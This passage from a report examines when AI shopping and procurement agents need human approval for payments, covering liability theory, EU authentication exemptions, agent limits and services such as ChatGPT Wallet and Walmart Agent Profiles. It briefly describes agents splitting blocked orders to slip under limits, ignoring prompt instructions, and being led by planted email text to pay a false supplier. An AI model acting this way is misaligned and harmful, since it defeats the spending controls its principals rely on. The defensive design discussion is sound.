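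By this reasoning, a company whose provider refunds wrong payments could let more payments through without approval, but only if the refunds are a serious threat to the provider. A 10% audit gives the provider only a 9% chance of paying for each error, far below the 50% at which liability stopped helping in Shavell's example. Before relaxing its approvals on these grounds, the company would need to audit more payments or charge the provider a multiple of each loss it finds.

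Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, every injured person sues and every firm can pay. The problem is that a firm is liable only if a court later decides that it took too little care, and the firm can't be sure where the court will draw the line. If C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) the average accident cost and R(x) the chance that the court finds the firm's care insufficient, the firm minimises

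C(x) + A(x)R(x).

More care makes accidents less costly on average and makes the firm less likely to be found at fault. If the firm is only slightly unsure of the court's standard, it takes too much care, because a little extra greatly reduces its chance of being found at fault. If it is very unsure, it takes too little, because a little extra hardly changes that chance.

Adding a minimum standard in advance always increases care in this model, so it helps if firms would otherwise take too little care and makes matters worse if they would take too much. Where it helps, the best minimum is normally below the socially best level of care, because the prospect of liability pushes firms above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in the proof published in 1990 and showed that the argument is complete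 under two mild extra assumptions about damages and the probability of an accident.

A provider may take too little or too much care if its customers will judge afterwards whether a hotel was "near the beach". If it has no idea whether they will accept a 20-minute walk, it may not bother to improve how well the agent judges distance. If it knows that nearly everyone accepts ten minutes but a few complain at 12, it may have the agent book only beachfront hotels or ask the customer about every room. Stating a maximum of 20 minutes would help in the first case but would not reduce the excessive caution in the second.

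There is also an argument for letting the advance check replace the later one. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that when courts make errors, the risk of an unpredictable lawsuit discourages useful activity. It proposes that meeting a safety standard should sometimes remove a firm's liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. The equivalent for agents is a contract that doesn't require the provider to refund orders the customer personally approved.

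A term that denies refunds for approved orders seems fair when the customer reads the order, and it might persuade a provider to offer an agent that makes non-refundable bookings. But a customer who catches 13.6% of wrong payments approves the other 86.4% and would get no refund for them. The provider would then save money by asking for approval more often, even if the extra requests made customers less attentive. If approved orders still qualified for a reduced refund, the provider would keep some reason to prevent mistakes itself.

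## Which payments count as significant

The break-even amounts in the last section are losses, and nobody knows the loss before a payment is made. When an agent asks to pay, its principal's software has a price, a seller and perhaps a description of the goods. An approval threshold is a rule, based on this information, for which payments a person must approve first. The simplest threshold is a single amount, such as $100.

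### Why a single amount is not enough

Suppose a company requires approval for any payment over $100 by an agent that buys data. In one day, the agent buys 50 nearly identical files at $100 each, spending $5,000 in total. No single payment exceeds $100, so nobody receives a request for approval.

A cumulative limit prevents this by adding the payments up. If the company also caps unapproved spending at $500 a day, the first five payments go through and the sixth needs approval. The company then has to decide which payments to add together, and each way of counting misses some.

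| Limit | What can still get through | Further limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per payment | $5,000 in a day, in 50 payments | $500 per day |
| $500 per calendar day | $1,000 in a few minutes around midnight | $500 in any 24 hours |
| $500 in any 24 hours | $15,000 in 30 days | A monthly total |
| $500 per agent | $5,000 a day from ten agents | One total for the whole company |

Banks have asked the same question about people. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asks the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether a cumulative limit covers the whole account or applies separately to the account holder and each person authorized to use it.

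A buyer can also split a large order. An agent whose $480 order is blocked may keep looking for a way to finish the task and find that six orders of $80 pass. A total for each seller catches this sooner than a daily total. With a cap of $200 per seller per week, the third $80 order needs approval.

A single small payment can commit the principal to a much larger one. A $1 trial that renews at $89 a month costs $980 in the first year. A $20 deposit may bind the buyer to a $4,000 contract, and a hotel booking that costs nothing today may carry a cancellation fee of one night's rate. The amount to compare with the limit is therefore the total the principal would owe if nobody took further action.

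### Six other triggers

Whether a payment can be reversed is the trigger most closely tied to the size of the loss. To apply it, the software needs the refund terms, the cancellation deadline and the payment rail. A rule that sends every non-refundable purchase to a person would include bus tickets and $2 data files, so it works better combined with a minimum amount. A $240 room with a $40 cancellation fee puts only $40 at risk until the deadline. The trigger misses purchases whose terms are wrong or contradictory, such as tickets from the airline whose two policy pages disagreed about refunds.

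A new seller is easy to detect if the company keeps a list of those it has paid before. The list should use a stable identifier, such as a tax number, because a fraudster can copy a name. Flagging every new seller raises many false alarms when the agent buys something unfamiliar, such as a family holiday, where nearly every seller is new. It also misses an established seller that starts to overcharge, and a dishonest seller could get onto the list with a genuine $5 sale before sending a bill for $5,000. The company should therefore approve a new seller only up to a limited amount at first. Goodwin recommends pausing for confirmation when the merchant is unusual, the amount is atypical, or the agent uses a new payment rail.

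To detect a purchase in an unusual category, the software can compare the code that card networks attach to each merchant with the codes from the agent's past purchases. The code describes the shop rather than the goods, so if an agent that normally orders office snacks buys $90 of gift cards at a supermarket, the purchase still looks like groceries. The comparison can also flag a purchase that somebody asked for, such as a company's first order of laboratory equipment.

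A change of bank details is a common sign of invoice fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier and asks for payment to a new account. The company needs a record of each supplier's last verified account and a phone number it held before the request. A reviewer can then call that number to confirm the change, although this also delays genuine changes. The check fails if the account on file was false from the start, or if the reviewer approves the change without calling. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that new EU rules will require payment firms to check that the payee's name matches the account identifier, and to decline the payment if it does not. That would stop a crude fraud, but not one that uses an account in a similar company name.

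Recurring commitments need approval at the start and again when the terms change. The software needs the price after any trial, the billing interval, the minimum term and the notice period, which sellers often put in their terms and conditions rather than at the checkout. Goodwin suggests that agent providers analyse these terms and warn the user about unfavourable ones before the purchase. With a $100 limit on cost over 12 months, a $3 monthly subscription would go through without approval, but an $89 one would not. The yearly cost of services that bill by use can't be reliably predicted, so those need a separate cap.

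The last trigger is the agent's own uncertainty. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent consult a set of rules before every consequential action and then proceed, correct itself or refer the decision to a person. They acknowledge that a language model may decide the same question differently from one run to the next, and that prompt injection can manipulate the model.

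To find out whether an agent's doubts are informative, a company has to compare them with audit results. Suppose an auditor reviews 200 payments the agent marked "certain" and finds six wrong, then reviews 50 it marked "unsure" and finds five wrong. The marking is useful, since the error rate is 3% in the first group and 10% in the second. But six of the eleven errors were in payments marked "certain." An agent's uncertainty is therefore a reason to add a request for approval, but its confidence doesn't justify skipping one that another trigger requires.

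Each trigger also adds to the reviewer's work. If six triggers each independently flag 5% of payments, together they flag about 26%. A company can reduce the number of flagged payments by recording which trigger caused each request, then narrowing or dropping triggers that almost never lead to a refusal or expose an error.

### From floor limits to fraud rates

Card payments have used approval thresholds for decades. Before shops had electronic terminals, cashiers made a paper imprint of the card and phoned for authorization only if the sale exceeded the shop's "floor limit". For smaller sales, they only checked the card number against a printed list of stolen cards. A thief could make many purchases just under the limit before the number appeared on the list.

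Electronic terminals made it cheap to check every purchase with the bank, and floor limits fell to zero in many places. The EMV standard for chip cards kept floor limits for terminals that approve some purchases offline, but added other tests. A terminal can add a purchase to an earlier one on the same card before comparing the total with the limit, which catches a sale split to stay under it. It can also send a random selection of smaller purchases to the bank for approval, and a cap on consecutive offline purchases forces a check with the bank once it is reached.

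In the EU, the equivalent threshold determines when a customer must complete strong customer authentication, the two-part proof of identity for electronic payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee of an online payment. The authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. This resembles approving a finished order, although the customer confirms nothing about the goods.

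The regulation exempts online payments of up to €30 from authentication if the previous exempt payments since the customer last authenticated total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The provider can use either test. Read literally, the €100 test lets a customer make four payments of €30 before the fifth needs authentication, because the first three total only €90. The FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021) sets the UK limit at £25 per payment, also with a cumulative cap.

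Restarting the count after an approval would be risky with agents. If a parent approved a $5 purchase and the software then reset a $500 cumulative limit, the agent could spend another $500 without asking. The approval request should show the total so far, and the parent should decide separately whether to allow more spending.

Two other exemptions cover trusted payees and recurring payments. Customers need to authenticate when they create or change a list of trusted payees, but not for each payment to someone on it. For a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, they authenticate at the start and whenever they change the series. Companies' own payment systems can also be exempt if the authorities are satisfied that they are at least as secure. A company whose agent pays through such a system can't rely on authentication to involve a person, so it has to set its own threshold.

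Larger payments can be exempt if the provider judges them to be low risk. How large depends on the provider's own fraud rate.

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate for a type of online payment is the value of unauthorized or fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type over 90 days. It includes fraud even if the money was later recovered. A bank with €100 million of online card payments and €50,000 of fraud has a rate of 0.05%, so it can exempt payments of up to €250.

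If fraud rises to €70,000, the rate is 0.07%, and the bank must report this to its regulator immediately. If the rate stays above 0.06% for a second quarter, the bank loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250. It can use that exemption again after one quarter at or below 0.06%. An auditor must examine the method and the reported rates at least once a year.

The maximum fraud rates for cards allow average fraud of 13 cents on a €100 payment and 15 cents on a €250 payment, so the permitted payment amount rises roughly in proportion as the fraud rate falls. The limit is stricter for a €500 payment, at 5 cents. A provider can't use this exemption above €500, however good its record. Even below these amounts, it must analyse each payment in real time, and can't exempt one that shows warning signs such as abnormal spending, malware or a high-risk location.

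Under this exemption, results found after payment determine how much customers must approve beforehand. A company can apply the same principle to an agent, but it has to measure errors in a random sample and count bad purchases that are not fraud, such as the family's badly located hotel.

These figures remain in force for now. As of 2 November 2026, the EU's replacement rules still needed a second vote in Parliament, a signature and publication, according to Berryman. RegTech Analyst reports that the new rules also require spending limits and blocking features.

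### Purchases below the federal micro-purchase threshold

The US government sets fixed dollar thresholds for small purchases, which vary by category. The general micro-purchase threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025, but the threshold is only $2,000 for construction and $2,500 for services covered by federal wage rules. Below the threshold, an authorized employee can usually buy with a government card without asking for competing quotes, provided the price is reasonable.

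Two other controls largely replace approval of each purchase. The card has a limit per purchase and another per billing cycle, and an approving official reviews the cardholder's statement and receipts afterwards. The $1 card limit of 2025 suspended this arrangement for many employees. Federal rules forbid splitting a larger purchase to stay below the threshold. To enforce that ban, the official has to look at several payments together, because two $9,000 orders to the same supplier on the same day may each look acceptable alone.

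### Official guidance on agents

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is one of the most detailed official accounts of when an AI agent should ask a person. It is guidance for organisations, not a law. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and IMDA revised it in May and June.

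IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint. High-stakes actions include "actions that may trigger liability". Irreversible actions include "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments". Atypical behaviour includes choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own boundaries, such as "requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount", although Yan's participants mostly set their rules to "ask".

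Taken literally, the second kind would require approval of every payment. IMDA evidently doesn't intend this, because it describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as "making a payment above a predefined amount". It also accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. A company that follows the framework still has to choose the payment amount that triggers approval.

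One of its case studies shows how to sort actions by more than size. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's fix for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%.

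IMDA gives no error rates for these groups, so the case doesn't show that Dayos divided them correctly. A two-week audit is reasonable for actions that stay reversible, but it would be too slow for a flight with only 24 hours of free cancellation.

IMDA also recommends enforcing approval in the system, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The system should refuse an action by default if no reviewer is available or if the action is of a new kind that no approval policy covers.

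Under the EU's payment rules, whether a person must authenticate an action depends on its risk of fraud. With some exemptions, the rules require authentication for account access, electronic payments and any other remote action that "may imply a risk of payment fraud or other abuses". The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary shopping. The UK has kept the EU's approach to authentication. In both places, a family or company that wants its agent to ask before booking a poor hotel has to write that rule itself.

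### Raising and lowering an agent's limit

A company can adapt the EU's method with Deming's rule by setting the limit at the cost of one approval ($3 in the earlier examples) divided by the highest error rate that the audit record leaves plausible. This assumes that each error loses the full price and that the reviewer catches every error. If an audit finds no errors, the limits at 95% confidence are as follows.

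| Payments audited without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3% | $100 |
| 299 | 1% | $300 |
| 998 | 0.3% | $1,000 |

At this cost, each additional payment without an error raises the limit by about a dollar. The full procedure has five steps.

1. Record the versions of the model, instructions and tools with every payment.
2. Start the agent with a small budget and audit every payment.
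3. After 99 payments without an error, let the agent make payments of up to $100 without approval, and continue auditing a random sample.
4. Recalculate the limit after each audit, using all the audited payments since the last change to the agent. Lower it immediately if the result is lower, but raise it no more than once a month.
5. Keep the cumulative limit, the other triggers and a fixed maximum amount, however good the record becomes.

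Starting small follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. Least privilege is the first of ten principles in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

If the auditor finds one wrong payment among 299, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%, and the limit falls from $300 to about $190. It returns to $300 once the agent has a record of roughly 470 payments with only that one error. The EU lets a provider exceed its permitted fraud rate for one quarter before it loses an exemption, which avoids punishing the provider for bad luck. A company can lower an agent's limit sooner than that, because a false alarm only leads to a few more requests for approval.

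The payments in the record should resemble those the new limit would allow. An agent that has made 299 good purchases of $20 has shown little about how well it chooses a $300 hotel room. The company can learn more from the larger orders that people have been approving, if it records what the agent proposed, whether the reviewer changed it, and how the purchase turned out.

Loosening one restriction at a time also helps. If a company raises the amount and adds new sellers in the same week, it won't know which change caused any new errors. When GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents, it began with its own employees, low-risk systems and no external tool connections, according to IMDA.

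### When the model changes

An agent might have a limit of $1,000 and no errors in 998 audited payments. Its provider then replaces the model with one that gets 2% of payments wrong. Two of the next 100 payments are wrong.

If the company combines the old and new records, it has two errors in 1,098 payments, and the formula still gives a limit of about $520 per payment. An error rate of 2% justifies only $150. If the company counts only the new model's payments, the limit falls to about $50. That is stricter than necessary, because 100 payments are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a limit that is too low is safer than one that is too high.

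The company should therefore not base the new model's limit on the old record. It can return to step 2 on the day of the update, before any errors appear. At 20 audited payments a day, the agent takes five days to return to a $100 limit, 15 days to reach $300 and 50 days to reach $1,000. If the provider updates the model every month, the agent never reaches $1,000.

To shorten this period, the company can run past requests through the new model with payment disabled and review the purchases that differ from the old ones. Prices and stock will have changed, so this can't fully replace live payments, but it may expose a serious fault before the agent spends any money. If the provider allows it, the company can also keep the old model for large purchases until the new one has its own record.

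A family that makes four purchases a month would need more than two years to reach 99. The EU's exemption avoids this problem by measuring fraud across all of a provider's customers. An agent provider could similarly publish audited error rates for each model version and type of purchase, and use them to set a starting limit for new customers. The family's first few purchases would still need approval, because its instructions might be vaguer than average.

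All of this depends on knowing that the model has changed. A company can require notice in its contract, and the software can look for sudden shifts in the prices or sellers the agent chooses. IMDA recommends that model updates, tool changes and unusual behaviour trigger a review. It suggests that a model update may need a full review and a minor prompt refinement only a light one. That distinction can be misleading for payments, because changing the instructions alone made the models that Shimizu and colleagues tested hold back from far more non-refundable bookings. A company that edits the sentence telling its agent when to buy should start a new record, even if the model is the same.

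## What consumer payment services have done

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released consumer agents that ask the user to approve every purchase. Walmart announced a service that also lets customers set a spending limit once and leave the agent to buy within it. These services are too new to have produced much evidence about mistakes, but OpenAI had already tried and withdrawn an earlier checkout, which did produce some results.

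### A fingerprint for every purchase

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. It built the service with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works through dots, the always-on agents OpenAI introduced in September. For now, only adults in the US with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and an eligible US-issued card can use it. OpenAI wants to start small and learn from real use, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*.

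A ChatGPT Wallet user adds a card once. Before each purchase, they review the items, the total and the selected card, then approve with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) explains that this creates a record of what the user authorized. The card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The real card is charged, but neither the agent nor the seller sees its details.

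This closely resembles AP2's "human present" mode. The fingerprint keeps the agent from approving its own purchases and is good evidence that the cardholder approved the order, but it doesn't show that the cardholder read it.

How much the review catches also depends on what the screen shows. In the family trip, a screen with the hotel's name and a total of $1,400 would let the parent spot a wrong price, but they would have to look up the distance to the beach. They might also miss that a fare is non-refundable unless the description includes it. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught more unsafe requests when the screen stated the consequence, so adding refund terms could prevent more mistakes than a stricter identity check.

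Users keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, so a buyer whose new kettle doesn't work has the same remedies as in any other card purchase. Sellers keep control of prices, delivery, returns and customer service. If the agent chose a working kettle that is too small, the buyer has to rely on the shop's returns policy, because the shop delivered what the buyer approved.

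OpenAI intends to eventually let users stop approving each purchase individually. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time. Users would approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. OpenAI promises stronger safeguards for these purchases, including biometric checks and clear records of authorization.

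### Why OpenAI withdrew its first checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT without visiting the seller's website. OpenAI removed it on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

OpenAI said the first version lacked the flexibility it wanted, Payments Dive reported. It decided to let sellers use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on "Buy in ChatGPT"* summarises a less flattering account from the news site The Information, which reported that people asked ChatGPT what to buy and compared the options, but very few completed a purchase there.

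The product also had practical faults. Clear Ads Agency's *OpenAI Just Quit Native Checkout. Here's What Actually Happened*, a marketing firm's blog post, reports that it had no multi-item cart, no live stock information and no way to remit sales tax. The post also reports that around a dozen Shopify sellers went live in total.

Daniel Danker, who oversees AI and product design at Walmart, told WIRED that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who end up buying) was a third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for those where shoppers clicked through to Walmart's website. PPC Land describes the figure as one of the first hard performance disclosures from a major retailer about this kind of shopping.

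The figure doesn't show what put people off. Those who click through to a shop may already be more eager to buy, and Walmart offered only some of its products inside ChatGPT. Someone who wanted both detergent and dog food had a good reason to go to the website, where they could put both in one basket.

The figure also doesn't compare approval with delegation, because a person completed the purchase either way. It suggests that saving shoppers a few clicks isn't enough to make them buy through an agent. After the withdrawal, Walmart put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, with links to the customer's Walmart account, loyalty benefits and payment. Etsy also began work on a ChatGPT app, expecting more control over the experience than Instant Checkout had allowed, according to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026).

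### Walmart's choice between approval and a limit

Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles on 21 October, and the company planned to launch them within a month. Each agent gets its own profile in the customer's Walmart account. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples.

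Rijo (2026) points out in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* that Walmart doesn't specify whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. In a 30-day month, an agent that places one $100 order a day could spend $3,000 under a daily limit of $100, but only $100 under a monthly limit of the same amount. A $100 limit per order wouldn't stop it from placing several orders a day.

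The profiles also make auditing easier. An agent that shops at Walmart today signs in with the customer's own credentials, so its purchases are mixed with the rest of the household's in the order history. With a profile, the agent's purchases appear in a separate list, which a parent can review in a few minutes. Because the shop compiles the list, it includes purchases that the agent failed to log. It covers only Walmart and its warehouse chain, Sam's Club.

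Walmart compares a profile to adding someone as a cardholder on a credit card. US cardholders usually have to pay for that person's purchases, so the comparison is more reassuring about control than about losses. An agent with a profile is less able to exceed its authority than a relative with a card, because Walmart can enforce its spending limit and the customer can switch the profile off at any time. But if the agent spends $90 on the wrong printer cartridges under a $100 limit, the customer has to return them.

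| Service | Who approves, and when | Up to what amount | What the customer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet now | The user, for each finished order | The total of that order | Return the item under the seller's terms, or use the card's dispute protections |
| ChatGPT Wallet as OpenAI plans it | The user, once for many purchases | A limit the user sets | Consult the record of what they authorized |
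| Agent Profiles with approval | The customer, for each purchase | The total of that order | Review the agent's purchases separately and delete the profile |
| Agent Profiles with a limit | The customer, when setting the limit | For example $50, $100 or $200 | Review the agent's purchases separately and delete the profile |

Other services also involve the customer in each purchase. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on the day of Walmart's announcement. It works in the background across a user's apps and can buy online with their approval, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Amazon's Buy for Me purchases goods from other companies' websites. Customers tap a button to request each purchase, according to Amazon's explanation, quoted in CBS News' *Walmart partners with OpenAI so shoppers can buy things directly in ChatGPT*.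 In January 2026, Walmart and Google announced that shoppers would be able to build a basket and buy it inside Gemini, Google's assistant (Fortune, 2026).

### Who enforces the customer's instructions

OpenAI's system checks the purchase in the wallet, before the network issues a token, while Walmart's checks it at the shop. Mastercard also wants shops to do some of this checking. Its guide for merchants, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, covers agents that order through a shop's programming interface rather than its web pages. It recommends that customers delegate access with OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password.

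The guide also lists tests for the shop to run. The shop's system should register what the customer intended, enforce the constraints and reject any request outside them. It should also verify the signature on the payment credential, according to Mastercard.

A shop that passed these tests would avoid the failure in Luitel's example, in which a shop sold a shirt to an agent whose user had told it only to look. But the shop earns money from the sale it is supposed to refuse, so the customer is better protected if the wallet or card issuer also enforces the limit.

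In October 2026, FIS Global, a large payment processor, called for virtual cards for agents, with built-in spending limits and lists of permitted sellers (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*). A card limit works at every shop, even those that don't recognise agents, but the issuer usually can't see what the agent is buying.

In Mastercard's guide, the interface that lets an agent start a return is optional. If a shop leaves it out, an agent could order a coat in seconds, but the customer would have to arrange the return themselves. That makes the purchase harder to reverse in practice, even if the shop's terms are generous.

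### Shops and banks that refuse agents

A seller can still refuse an order that the user has approved. On 11 November, two days before the Wallet launched, United Airlines announced that it would restrict agents on its digital platforms, including those that arrive through travel agencies and aggregators. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September and told users that unauthorized agents violate its conditions of use. Amazon had already sued the startup Perplexity in November 2025 over purchases that its browser agent, Comet, allegedly made in secret, The Straits Times reported.

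Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab also block unauthorized third-party agents from moving customers' money, and that Schwab sees a double-digit number of attempts each week.

Blocking outside agents is the crudest form of advance authorization because it stops all their payments, right or wrong. If 1% of an agent's purchases are wrong, the shop turns away 99 good orders for each bad one. Some of those customers will place the order themselves and lose only time.

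The policy makes more sense for a bank than for a shop, because a customer can return a coat but may never recover a wire transfer. Retailers also have commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon blocks Muse while promoting its own tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. It has also moved to restrict OpenAI's agents, even though it announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. Amazon's decisions are therefore weak evidence of how often outside agents make mistakes.

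OpenAI warns that websites may unintentionally block agents and that fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases, causing them to be declined or cancelled. Many shops tuned their defences to stop automated checkouts and now have to distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, and is working with fraud-prevention firms such as Forter and Riskified.

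When this happens, the user has spent time reviewing an order and gets nothing for it. A late cancellation is worse than an immediate decline, because a family that believes it has booked a hotel will stop looking and may learn of the cancellation only after prices have gone up.

### What the numbers measure

Most of the available figures describe how many people could shop through an agent. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and people have downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, according to the data firm Sensor Tower. Neither number measures how many purchases the agents made or how many were wrong. Walmart's conversion rate is closer to what a principal needs to know, but it would count a mistaken purchase as a sale.

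OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate whole purchases to agents. In a Walmart (2026) transcript of a Morgan Stanley conference, an executive described putting weekly purchases such as groceries and laundry detergent "on autopilot". These statements describe plans and are not evidence that customers want this or that agents do it well.

It is also too early to calculate a complete dispute rate for ChatGPT Wallet. A purchase made on launch day may not appear on a card statement until mid-December. The cardholder then has 60 days to report a billing error, so cardholders could still dispute first-day purchases until mid-February 2027.

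Even a dispute rate that counted every dispute would miss many bad purchases. A customer who approved a poorly located hotel usually has no grounds for a chargeback, so the mistake isn't recorded. A low rate would show that agents rarely pay for goods that fail to arrive or don't match the order, but the agents could still be choosing badly.

The share of purchases that users approve is as hard to interpret as the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Abandoned purchases are just as ambiguous, because a shopper who gives up at the approval screen may have found the check annoying or noticed a mistake.

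Return rates would be more informative for physical goods. Since Agent Profiles separate an agent's purchases from the customer's own, Walmart could compare how often customers return each. It would need to compare similar products, because people return far more clothes than detergent. It could also compare return rates between agents that need approval for each purchase and agents that have a spending limit. But customers choose the setting themselves, and cautious ones may also give clearer instructions, so Walmart would have to assign the settings at random for a fair test.

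### Approving purchases or approving instructions

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, thinks that users will not and should not keep approving every purchase. Wagman calls an agent that has to ask each time "a faster checkout button, not an agent", and wants the user to approve the instruction instead, including the trade-offs they accept and the conditions under which the agent must check with them again.

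The argument for keeping approval, which Wagman also makes, is that nobody has settled who pays when a delegated purchase goes wrong. The loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the seller whose agent negotiated worse terms for the user, the platform that ranked the options or the firm that processed the payment. The open question is whether companies should offer delegation before they agree on who pays.

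Instant Checkout gives Wagman some support. It was close to a faster checkout button, and few people used it. But its missing cart and small number of sellers could by themselves explain the low use. Some evidence also suggests that people aren't eager to delegate. In Yan's experiment, most of the people who wrote standing rules wanted the assistant to ask before spending. No real money was at stake, so the choices Walmart's customers make between approval and a spending limit will be better evidence.

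Approval mostly leaves the loss with the user, who confirmed the order with a fingerprint and will find it hard to blame the provider. With a delegated purchase, the user is little more likely to recover the money from the bank or an honest seller, but can at least argue that the provider's agent ignored a clear instruction. The advantage of approval is that a user who reads carefully may stop the purchase.

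Reviewing a purchase before payment costs a single household little. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a review with the most informative design typically took 33 seconds, which costs about 18 cents if the user values their time at $20 an hour. If 1% of purchases are wrong and the user catches half of those, the review is worth it when a mistake would cost more than about $37. If the user catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, that threshold rises to about $135. This calculation ignores delay and assumes that nobody checks the purchase afterwards.

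On these assumptions, requiring approval is excessive for a $12 bottle of detergent, especially one the family has bought before and can return, but well worth the half minute for a $1,400 hotel room. Walmart's examples of $50 to $200 are sensible if the limit applies to each order and the customer also checks the monthly total. Wagman's case is stronger for some purchases that can't wait for approval, such as concert tickets that go on sale while the customer is asleep.

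Wagman's proposal to settle liability in advance would let insurers price the risk of larger purchases, and a provider could offer insurance along with a higher spending limit. Wagman doubts that the companies writing the payment protocols will settle liability unprompted, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

Wagman also calls for a duty of loyalty, modelled on the disclosure and best-interest rules for brokers and financial advisers. OpenAI takes no commission on Wallet purchases for now, Constantin reports, citing CNBC. If it began to take one, and earned more from some hotels than from others, a user who approves each order would at least see the hotel before paying. A user who had delegated the whole trip would see only the result, and would not know there was anything to check unless OpenAI disclosed the commission.

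## What procurement and company spending have shown

Companies usually divide the work of requesting, choosing and paying for goods, so several people see each purchase. An agent can now do most of these jobs. If a company lets one agent do all of them, every step still takes place, but the company loses the checks between them.

### The purchasing chain

Suppose a factory needs 10 boxes of filters at $120 each. The purchase usually goes through seven steps.

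1. A maintenance worker writes a request for 10 boxes.
2. The manager who holds the budget approves spending $1,200.
3. A buyer picks a supplier and sends a purchase order, which commits the company to buy on stated terms.
4. A warehouse clerk counts the boxes when they arrive and records a receipt.
5. An accounts clerk compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the receipt, which accountants call a three-way match.
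6. A finance manager releases the payment.
7. An auditor later examines a sample of payments.

The manager's approval is the main check on whether the factory needs the filters at all. The three-way match comes after the company has committed to the purchase but before it pays. If the supplier delivers 10 boxes and bills for 12, the clerk refuses to pay the extra $240.

Separation of duties, which GAO also requires of federal managers, means that no single person controls a purchase from start to finish. A dishonest buyer can send an order to an invented supplier, but still needs a warehouse clerk to record goods that never came. The rule also catches honest mistakes, because each person works from different information. The clerk, for example, counts boxes instead of relying on what the buyer meant to order.

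### One agent at every step

Suppose one agent handles the whole purchase and misreads a request for 10 boxes as 100. It approves $12,000, which is within its limit, and orders 100 boxes. The supplier ships and bills for 100. The agent records the receipt from the shipping notice, finds that the order, receipt and invoice agree, and pays. If a separate manager had approved $1,200 for the purchase, the $12,000 order would have exceeded that approval.

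A three-way match finds disagreements between documents. When one agent writes or interprets all of them, its first mistake carries through and the documents agree, so the match misses the error. An attacker could exploit the same access by planting text in an email that leads the agent to add a false supplier, place an order, mark the goods as received and pay the bill.

The company can restore the separation of duties without involving a person at every step. It can give the agent a login that creates orders but can't add suppliers, record receipts or release money. A warehouse clerk or a scanner at the loading door can record deliveries, and fixed code can run the match. A person then needs to approve only new suppliers, changed bank details and orders above the approval threshold. The auditor should start from the bank statement, which the agent can't edit.

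Dividing the steps among several agents also helps, but if the agents all run on the same model, it helps less than dividing the steps among several people. The best-documented example comes from a small office shop.

### Project Vend's first shopkeeper

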